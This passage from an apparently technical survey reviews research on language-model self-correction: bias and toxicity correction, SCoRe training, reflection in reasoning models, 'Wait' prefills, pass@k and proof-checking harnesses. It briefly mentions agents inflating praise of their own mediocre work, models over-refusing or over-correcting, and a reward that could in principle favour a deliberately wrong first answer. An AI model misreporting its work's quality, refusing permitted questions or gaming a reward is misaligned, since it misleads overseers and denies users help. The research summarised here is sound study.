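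The comparison also favours the shift, because it used the best combination of layer and strength for each model, while only two versions of the prompt were tested. A search over many prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### The argument that moral self-correction is a shortcut

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that a correction prompt gives the model a shortcut to a better answer but leaves the underlying associations in place. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on BBQ, pronoun questions and RealToxicityPrompts, and used probes to measure how closely its activations resembled those for toxic or biased text.

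Correction improved the model's answers on all three tests but barely changed the activations. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 2, the later layers' scores ranged only from about 0.98 to 1.03. One of the tested instructions included the right answer and raised accuracy from about 0.63 to 1.00, but the activations still resembled those for biased statements. On the multiple-choice questions, repeated correction reduced this resemblance in the attention heads but increased it in the feed-forward layers, which researchers believe store much of a model's knowledge.

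The written answers supported the argument more strongly. In one, the model completed a news item about a footballer whom US Soccer had suspended for calling opponents "a bunch of cowards". Over two more rounds, it added that many people found the remark insensitive and that she had apologised, but it repeated the insult each time. Liu and colleagues found that for 87% of 300 prompts, the model similarly left the toxic phrase in and mostly added text.

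However, adding context can be a reasonable correction, because a news report that quotes an insult is not an insult. The probe results are also ambiguous. A model has to process the stereotype about grandfathers and phones to reject it, so its activations may resemble those for a biased statement whether or not it relies on the stereotype. On the multiple-choice tests, all the improvement came in the first round, when the instruction accompanied the original question. Those results therefore measure the effect of an instruction given in advance, as in the 2023 study, and provide little evidence about revision.

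*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives stronger evidence. In cases where a model had avoided a stereotype, the researchers asked it whether a related text stereotyped a particular group. It answered correctly 63–67% of the time, while guessing would score about 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned small models on different kinds of text. Including detailed explanations of why a situation involved a stereotype usually made the models worse at avoiding it than before. Text that linked the situation directly to fair treatment worked better, which suggests that the models had learned what to answer without learning why.

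### What would decide between the two accounts

In both accounts, a correction prompt changes activations but cannot change the weights, so any association stored in the weights survives. The accounts differ on whether that association still affects the answer once the prompt is in place.

Lee and colleagues showed that adding the shift is enough to change behaviour, but not that the correction prompt's effect depends on it. A more direct test would keep the prompt and remove the shift's direction from the activations as the model revises. If the prompt stopped working, that would be good evidence for their account. If it still worked, its effect must come from some other mechanism.

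The similarity between the shift and the steering vectors also needs a better control. The shift compares a toxic answer with a clean one, and these texts would produce different activations no matter why the model wrote them. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the shift before the revision begins. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a measurement, in which the activation at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly a personality trait will appear in the response.

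Cosine similarity is also an imperfect guide to whether steering vectors work by the same mechanism. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors built from the same data with different prompt formats had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but tended to work well or badly on the same datasets. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that steering methods could closely reproduce the activations caused by a prompt with vectors that hardly resembled each other.

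*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested simple anti-bias prompts on hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The prompts failed once the input included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although earlier studies had suggested that such prompts could eliminate bias. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between races or genders. Removing directions associated with race and gender from the activations kept the difference below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

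This supports the shortcut argument for hiring, since the associations kept affecting decisions despite the prompt. It does not rule out the steering account for toxicity. A hiring decision can be biased even if it is worded politely, but toxicity is a property of the words the model writes, so pushing the model towards polite words may be enough to correct it.

### Follow-ups on newer models

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated correction prompts to Zephyr-7B for up to ten rounds. Toxicity fell, then levelled off within six rounds on average. When they inserted an immoral instruction at the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the activations immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the earlier moral instructions. The correction therefore seems to depend on the latest instruction, as both accounts would predict.

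In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how pleasant or unpleasant the word "person" appeared in a model's activations after lists of attributes such as "young", "black" and "tall". They recorded how much this varied when they swapped the attributes. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking the model to review its understanding for bias reduced the variance by 73–88% on average. A version of the request without explicit guidance still reduced it by 69%, so simply asking the model to reconsider may account for much of the effect.

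The gaps between particular groups shrank less reliably, in only 53–70% of cases. This measure divides each gap by the overall spread, so it can rise even when a gap shrinks, if the spread shrinks faster. If a gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12 while the spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the measure rises from 0.20 to 0.24. But the models' answers also showed unequal treatment. When Llama-3-8B had first judged a description contrary to common expectations, it changed its answer to "cannot be evaluated" 86.5% of the time if the description mentioned a heterosexual person and 48.1% of the time if it mentioned a homosexual person.

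A correction prompt can also make results worse overall. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such a prompt to four open-weight models on six bias tests and two general reasoning tests, and average scores fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 95.2 to 91.0 on BBQ and from 72.4 to 20.6 on a test based on online comments. The second drop is so large that refusals or unreadable answers may have contributed.

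They also prefilled the models' reasoning with a biased step, such as the claim that a chief executive must be dominant. The models wrote words such as "Wait" or "But" in 12–33% of cases, but usually still reached the biased conclusion. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) likewise found that bias can build up during reasoning, although switching reasoning off made performance worse. After Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to revise biased reasoning, a correction prompt no longer lowered its score, but raised it by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Most of the improvement already appeared in the trained model's first answers.

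### Why tone is easier to correct than logic

A reader can often recognise an insult from a few words, but may have to follow every step of a proof to find an error. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) notes that toxicity is also easier to infer from language than a social stereotype is. Ease of detection matters because, in the in-context alignment experiment on stereotypes, the gains from revision depended on how accurately the model judged its own answers.

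The critique also doesn't need to be as precise as it does for a calculation, where a false objection may lead a model to replace the right number with a wrong one. If a critique exaggerates what is wrong with instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model still removes them, and many different replies would be acceptable. This may be why the revisions in *Constitutional AI* improved despite the poor critiques.

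The choice of prompts also helped Bai and colleagues' loop. People or models had designed the prompts to draw out harmful answers, so the loop had many bad answers to repair and few good ones to spoil. In ordinary use, where most first answers are acceptable, the loop could spoil more answers than it repairs, even if it rarely spoils a good one.

### Over-correction, blandness and shared blind spots

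In the 2023 experiments, the same instruction under-corrected or over-corrected for bias depending on how much reinforcement learning from human feedback the model had received. Ganguli and colleagues asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, changing only the student's race, and told them not to consider race. Early in this training, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than a white one. It treated the two equally after about 600 training steps, but by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to recommend admitting the Black student.

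Too much correction can also make answers harsh or bland. When Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for too long, the model responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Refusals are another form of over-correction. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B refused questions about intelligence after one review prompt but answered them after another with the same meaning.

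On some tests, a model can score well just by being cautious in this way. Liu and colleagues used only the BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. The 2023 study also included versions that supplied the missing fact, for example that the grandson was struggling with the app. Accuracy on these stayed high when the models were asked to avoid bias, so they had not simply stopped answering.

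A model used as the judge may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the answer, including stereotypes. Automatic scores also miss some problems. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model completed a sentence about punching and kicking someone with "child-sized temples". The toxicity score fell from 0.975 to 0.001 after revision, but the new version began with the same punch and went on to describe the victim's fear.

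## Comparisons with models trained to reason

A harness has to prompt the model each time a critique is needed. Developers can instead train a model to check its work unprompted. This training might only teach the model to run the same self-correction loop without the harness. It might also give the model abilities that no prompt can bring out, or improve its first answers so much that an outer loop has few errors left to correct. The improvement in first answers seems to be the largest of these effects.

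### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems. When they prompted it to look for a possible error and rewrite its solution, its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

To teach the model to correct itself, the researchers had it answer and revise many training problems, then fine-tuned it on the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Revision still lowered its accuracy, from 55.4% to 41.2%. These examples never showed the model leaving a right answer alone. When the researchers added examples that did, revision raised accuracy by 0.4 points. A second method, which paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, raised it by 1.8 points. When they added examples of right answers left alone to that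 method too, revision no longer corrected or spoiled any answer.

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why imitation fails. First, the examples contain the old model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model makes different ones. In their tests, it became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own. Second, a model can fit the training data by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. It still has the second, because solving a problem at once and changing nothing earns the same reward as correcting a mistake.

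Their method, SCoRe, therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The first answers stay as flawed as before, so the model can earn more only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, the second answer earns these rewards:

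| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

In this example, a correction scores 3 in total over both attempts and two right answers score only 2, so the formula could in principle favour a wrong first answer. The maths results show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

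| Method | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| No training, *Self-Refine* prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| Imitating wrong-to-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 15.6 points, measures the change in the effect of revision, not a rise in accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The share of right answers spoiled by revision fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

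Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% at the first attempt. Training for revision added 2.6 points to final accuracy, or 13 problems out of 500, but required the model to write a second answer. Kumar and colleagues also compared methods using equal computation, which many studies of prompted revision do not do. Majority voting over 32 solutions per problem improved accuracy by 7.4%, while writing 16 solutions and revising each one improved it by 10.5%. On a programming test, revision raised SCoRe's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% and the untrained model's from 53.7% to 56.7%.

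The researchers trained for only one round of revision, so the two-state chain may not predict the effect of further rounds. Ma, Wang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in *S2R*, which first trains a model to imitate examples of self-checking and self-correction, and then applies reinforcement learning.

### Self-checking without a reward for it

SCoRe rewards revision directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that began to check itself without such a reward. DeepSeek-AI trained it from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

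For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored each one against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token in the right answers more likely, including any steps that check the work. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

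On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its use of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. But the list also includes "but" and "however", and the answers grew much longer, so checking may not have taken up a larger share of the text. The word "wait" became much more common after step 8,000, and the company's doubling of the maximum answer length at about step 8,200 may have contributed to this.

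*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" when given 500 maths questions, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The paper also found that a common form of the training method divides each answer's update by its length, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Some of the growth in answer length may therefore come from this division and not from better reasoning.

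Reinforcement learning made self-checking more frequent but did not create it. To test whether the checking caused the gain in accuracy, researchers have forced models to check more.

### Adding the word "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model, then controlled how long the Qwen model reasoned. A reasoning model writes a special token when it has finished thinking. To make it continue, the harness blocks that token and adds "Wait" to the reasoning. This is a form of prefill in the middle of an answer, like the prefilled reasoning blocks described earlier.

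In one example, the model miscounts the "r"s in "raspberry" and is about to finish with the answer 2. After the harness adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, spells the word out again and counts 3.

Using "Wait" repeatedly raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Accuracy levelled off after six uses, and blocking the model from ending its reasoning too often could trap it in repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. With two extensions, "Wait" gained one AIME problem, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" gained none. On graduate-level science questions, all three words raised accuracy from 57.6% to 59.6%.

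The fine-tuning mattered more than the word, raising AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 50.0% with only 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from its original training text, and that the examples activated this ability.

Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that s1's accuracy rises with reasoning length mainly because, at the shorter lengths, the harness cuts the model off and forces an answer. In three runs on the AIME with each of four other models, adding "Wait" twice changed accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points. After the first "Wait", the models kept their answer in 70–99% of cases. One model, asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, answered wrongly, corrected itself after the first "Wait" and returned to the wrong answer after the second. Wu added the word to finished replies and resent the conversation,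 so this test is closer than s1's method to sending a follow-up message that expresses doubt. The small gains could also come from models switching answers at random.

### Errors that models miss in their own text

"Wait" had a much larger effect in an experiment with planted errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted text is "The answer is 3." When the text was in the user's message, the model objected and gave the right answer. When it was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting the error.

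Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the share of the accuracy with user errors that disappears when the errors are the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own errors / accuracy with user errors)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, and 28% of the time after the same error in its own turn, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models clearly failed to correct many errors in their own turns that they could correct in a user's.

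Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. One reason may be that the planted answer looks complete, so the most likely next token ends the turn, and any extra word prevents this. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. On these tests, "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

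Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in several widely used collections of assistant conversations contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical examples in two collections of text written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such texts, almost none of them about maths, reduced its blind spot on the tests by 76.0%. Activation steering also made the model correct itself more often. Tsui found a direction that separates a user's errors from the model's own, and shifted activations towards the user's side. "Wait" barely moved activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in another way.

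The 64.5% figure is based on errors planted as prefills, many of which the model would rarely make, so it does not estimate how many real mistakes a model could correct. When Tsui collected real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. This is a lower bound on what the models knew, but it suggests that correcting most of their own mistakes takes more than a reminder to look again. It also helps explain why "Wait" improved results so much on planted errors and so little on the AIME.

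### How often reflection corrects an answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, keep thinking and reach it again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra thinking achieves. They collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and used another language model to find every candidate answer. They defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

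More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer, whether right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. That share is lower than the recovery rate, the percentage of wrong answers corrected, because it includes the many reflections that began with a right answer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 reflections, of which 850 start from a right answer, and corrects 20 wrong ones. The corrections make up 2% of all reflections but 13% of the 150 that started from a wrong answer.

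Reflection after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 17–48% of the tokens. In a separate test, stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reasoning had removed about a fifth of the errors. That gain is modest in points but useful for a model that is usually right. This definition of reflection leaves out any checking of intermediate steps before the first complete answer, which may be where much of the useful self-correction happens.

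Kang and colleagues also found that training on reflective text has a benefit these counts don't measure. They cut off examples of successful reasoning at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on each version, with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the most reflective version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for 0.3. The researchers suggest that extra reflection exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

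The same pattern held for reinforcement learning. It improved first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and by 4.6 and 0.3 points in a 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the share of training examples that contained a real correction from none to all had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models corrected a wrong answer. This agrees with SCoRe's finding that imitation is a poor way to teach correction.

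### A task with no single right answer

Results on maths problems, which have one right answer, may overstate or understate how useful a second look is on other tasks. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test.

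Three language models judged each question, and any one of them could reject it. Of 256 first attempts, 59 passed. The models writing the questions then had to explain each failure, write advice for themselves and try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

Of the 567 revisions in the paper that still failed, 85% repeated the same kind of failure, such as copying a known question. Some repetition would occur by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. A random benchmark gave 75%, so persistence accounted for about 11 percentage points.

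The rise to 44% is close to what a second attempt alone would produce. If 23% of new questions pass, replacing the other 77% with fresh attempts should bring the total to about 41%. Asking for a replacement without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. The harness also retried only questions that the judges had rejected, so it kept every valid one, as it would have with oracle labels. The gain could have been smaller if valid questions had also been replaced.

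Models marketed for their reasoning gained about 22 points, roughly the same as the other models, according to the published averages for each model. A separate statistical test in the paper found a slight disadvantage for reasoning models. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and each completed only eight sessions, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

For maths, the results of Kang and colleagues suggest that an outer loop helps a reasoning model little unless it adds new evidence, such as the result of running the model's code. The model has already reconsidered its answer, and asking it to do so again can make the answer worse, as in the Game of 24 experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

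### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If training mostly improves the first answer, it may have taught the model something new. It may also have made the model give more reliably an answer that it could already produce now and then. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p,

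pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two questions. The base model solves the first half the time and the second 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| Attempts per question | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

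In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do far better than their base models with one attempt per question, but the base models can solve more questions when both get enough attempts. This pattern appeared in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more frequent but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's output, by contrast, could extend that range.

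Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same benefit without training. They sampled answers in proportion to a power of the probability the base model gives them:

new probability of an answer ∝ (original probability)^α, with α > 1

This favours answers that are likely as a whole, which is not the same as choosing the most likely token each time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 but leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. With α = 2, sharpening only the choice of opening raises the first opening's probability from 0.6 to 0.69. Sharpening whole answers instead gives the first opening a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and the second a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the second is chosen with a probability of 0.73.

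It is impossible to list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's procedure repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It needs no answer key or training, but it uses much more computation than writing one answer. On several tests, it performed almost as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, and it did better than that model on some tests outside maths. This is strong evidence that much of the trained model's advantage was already present in the base model's probabilities.

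Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by using steering vectors to trigger kinds of reasoning, such as checking or backtracking, in base models at suitable moments. This closed as much as 91% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models while steering about 12% of the tokens. The method still needed information from a reasoning model about when to steer, so learning the timing may be a large part of what reasoning training adds.

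### Replies to the case against new ability

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of a correct answer within 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. On this stricter measure, the trained models kept an advantage that ordinary pass@k had hidden.

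Another reply is that most of the tested models had too little training. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

The two sides may also mean different things by "ability". Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the proof about 35% of the time. Training has only made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, but a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts would record this as a new ability.

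This matters because a model trained with the method described for DeepSeek-R1 learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is enough to start learning. The model could never start with the ten-step proof, but it could start with problems of one or two steps and work up to it.

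A reply from 2026 shows that the length limit can also distort these comparisons. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained small models with a fixed cap on the length of each answer, as developers usually do to save money, and tested them with larger caps. These are average accuracies on 60 AIME problems for Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens:

| Token limit in the test | Before this training | After this training |
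|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training seems to have multiplied the model's ability by five when the limit is 8,000 tokens, but to have reduced it by more than a quarter when the limit is 64,000. The original model reached the 8,000-token limit in 95% of its attempts, so much of the apparent gain came from learning to finish within it. Adding "Wait" up to four times when a version trained with a 4,000-token cap was about to stop did not change its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit, so stopping early was not the only problem.

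The starting model was already a reasoning model, so the experiment cannot show what reinforcement learning adds to a true base model. It does show that a loss of ability may come from the training recipe. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened reasoning produced the same ceiling without reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on naturally short reasoning did not. A fall in pass@k after training could also come from the recipe rather than from a limit of the method.

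The evidence for concentration is strongest for short training runs on problems that the base model sometimes solves. For long training on varied tasks, drawing a fixed number of samples from the base model is too weak a test to rule out new abilities. The dispute matters most when a harness has a reliable checker. A harness with a full test suite can draw 100 attempts and keep the one that passes, so it can use answers that the model rarely gives. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test and needs the first answer to be right.

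### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation links prompting and training directly. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt. Anthropic researchers described the idea in 2021, and Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, give it a simple objective:

θᵤ = the weights θ′ that minimise D( P_θ(· | u) ‖ P_θ′(·) )

Here u is the prompt, θ are the original weights and θᵤ the new ones. P_θ(· | u) is the original model's distribution of answers with the prompt, and P_θ′(·) is the new model's distribution without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first. For a single token with possible values i,

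D = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the prompt tells the model to be sad, and the next word can only be "grey" or "bright". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the prompt, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it, so D is 0.83. If training brings the unprompted probabilities to 0.5 each, D falls to 0.19. D reaches zero when they match the prompted probabilities.

The original model answers varied questions with the prompt in place. At every token of those answers, training compares the two distributions and adjusts a small set of added weights. This doesn't require checking whether the answers are right. Stopping training early gives a weaker version of the prompt's effect, much as a smaller λ does in context steering.

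Bhargava and colleagues tested this with worked examples for six sets of reasoning, programming and knowledge questions. The new models, with no examples in their input, came within 1.4% of the original model's accuracy with the examples. Training one set of examples into a model lowered its accuracy on the other tests by at most 3.4%. For general instructions, the gap from the original model was larger, up to 8%. The trained-in effect also faded less over long conversations than the effect of an ordinary prompt.

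Supplied context and training can produce nearly the same behaviour, at least for short prompts. Training a model to match a prompted model also copies the prompted model's mistakes, since the prompted model is the only standard. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a related method, but it trained the model to match the output of a whole self-correction loop rather than a single prompt.

People can read and edit a system prompt, but not a rule in the model's weights. However, a rule in the weights cannot be lost from the conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was.

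### Learning a prompt from experience

The opposite approach keeps the weights fixed and stores what the system learns from trial and error in its prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) runs a system on a few training tasks and gives a language model a record of each run, including scores and any error messages. The model writes a diagnosis and a revised prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt, keeps it if it helps, and repeats the process. It keeps several prompts, each the best on at least one task, so that a prompt with a rare strength can contribute to later versions.

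A reward in reinforcement learning is usually a single number for a whole attempt. A written record of the attempt can show that the system searched for the wrong name or broke a formatting rule, so one failure can lead directly to a useful instruction. In the first version of the GEPA paper, GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning by 10% on average over four tasks, and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

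This self-correction loop uses external feedback, since the scores come from outside the model, so it does not conflict with the poor results for intrinsic self-correction. The model also revises a prompt that will be used for many future questions, so a harness can test each revision on examples with known answers before using it. The harness cannot test the answer to a new question this way.

The comparison is less informative about the limits of each method. The reinforcement learning runs trained a small set of added weights with about 24,000 attempts, far fewer than a company would use to build a reasoning model. With little data, a few well-chosen sentences in the prompt can easily improve a model more than a slight change to its weights. DeepSeek's large training run raised AIME accuracy by more than 60 points, and nothing in GEPA's results suggests that a rewritten prompt could have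 done the same for DeepSeek's base model.

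## Results from harnesses built for long tasks

GEPA rewrites a prompt, which is only one part of a harness. Systems for long tasks combine supplied context with correction loops and may call a model hundreds of times to write a proof or build an application. They often do much better than a single call, but the improvement usually comes from the feedback that tests and tools provide.

### A loop for Olympiad proofs

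One successful loop used no tools at all. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models write and check proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. They switched off web search and code, so all the feedback came from the model itself. The loop has six steps:

1. The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour first and tells the model to offer a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof.
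2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a grader. It checks every step and writes a "bug report", but does not try to fix anything.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the harness returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the check five times and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

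The grader separates critical errors from gaps in justification. Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 would then imply 2 > 3. A gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. When the grader finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest, so a single report can cover the whole proof.

Step 2 gives the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and in step 1 it almost always used them all. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finishing the proof rather than correcting mistakes.

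The five checks protect against a grader that sometimes misses errors. If the grader overlooks a fatal error 20% of the time, and each check is independent, a flawed proof will pass all five only 0.03% of the time. If the grader cannot recognise the error at all, the proof will pass every time. Repeated checks also reject some sound proofs. If the grader wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof will pass all five checks only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang observed that their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure its accuracy.

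The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 (83%, although the paper prints 85.7%). MathArena, an independent testing project, had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. Those scores already included extra computation, because each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best for human grading. MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, or 92nd place.

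The loop did better than choosing one of 32 attempts, so a few extra tries cannot explain the whole gain. But Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until they had a solution, and they do not report the total computation. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints for two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. It later solved both without hints, using more computation.

This success is consistent with the poor results for self-critique on school maths, where most first answers were already right, whereas Huang and Yang found that most of the models' first drafts were poor. The grader can also check a written proof step by step. All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt depended on a false claim that every tile in a grid must lie entirely in one of two regions.

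Models have since done much better. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (March 2026) reports full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad.

### Separating the builder from the evaluator

An evaluator can use the software it is judging, which it can't do with a proof. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), an engineer at Anthropic describes harnesses in which one agent builds an application and another evaluates it.

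The engineer separated the roles because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good. A separate evaluator was also too generous at first, since it was a language model judging a language model's work. But the engineer found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

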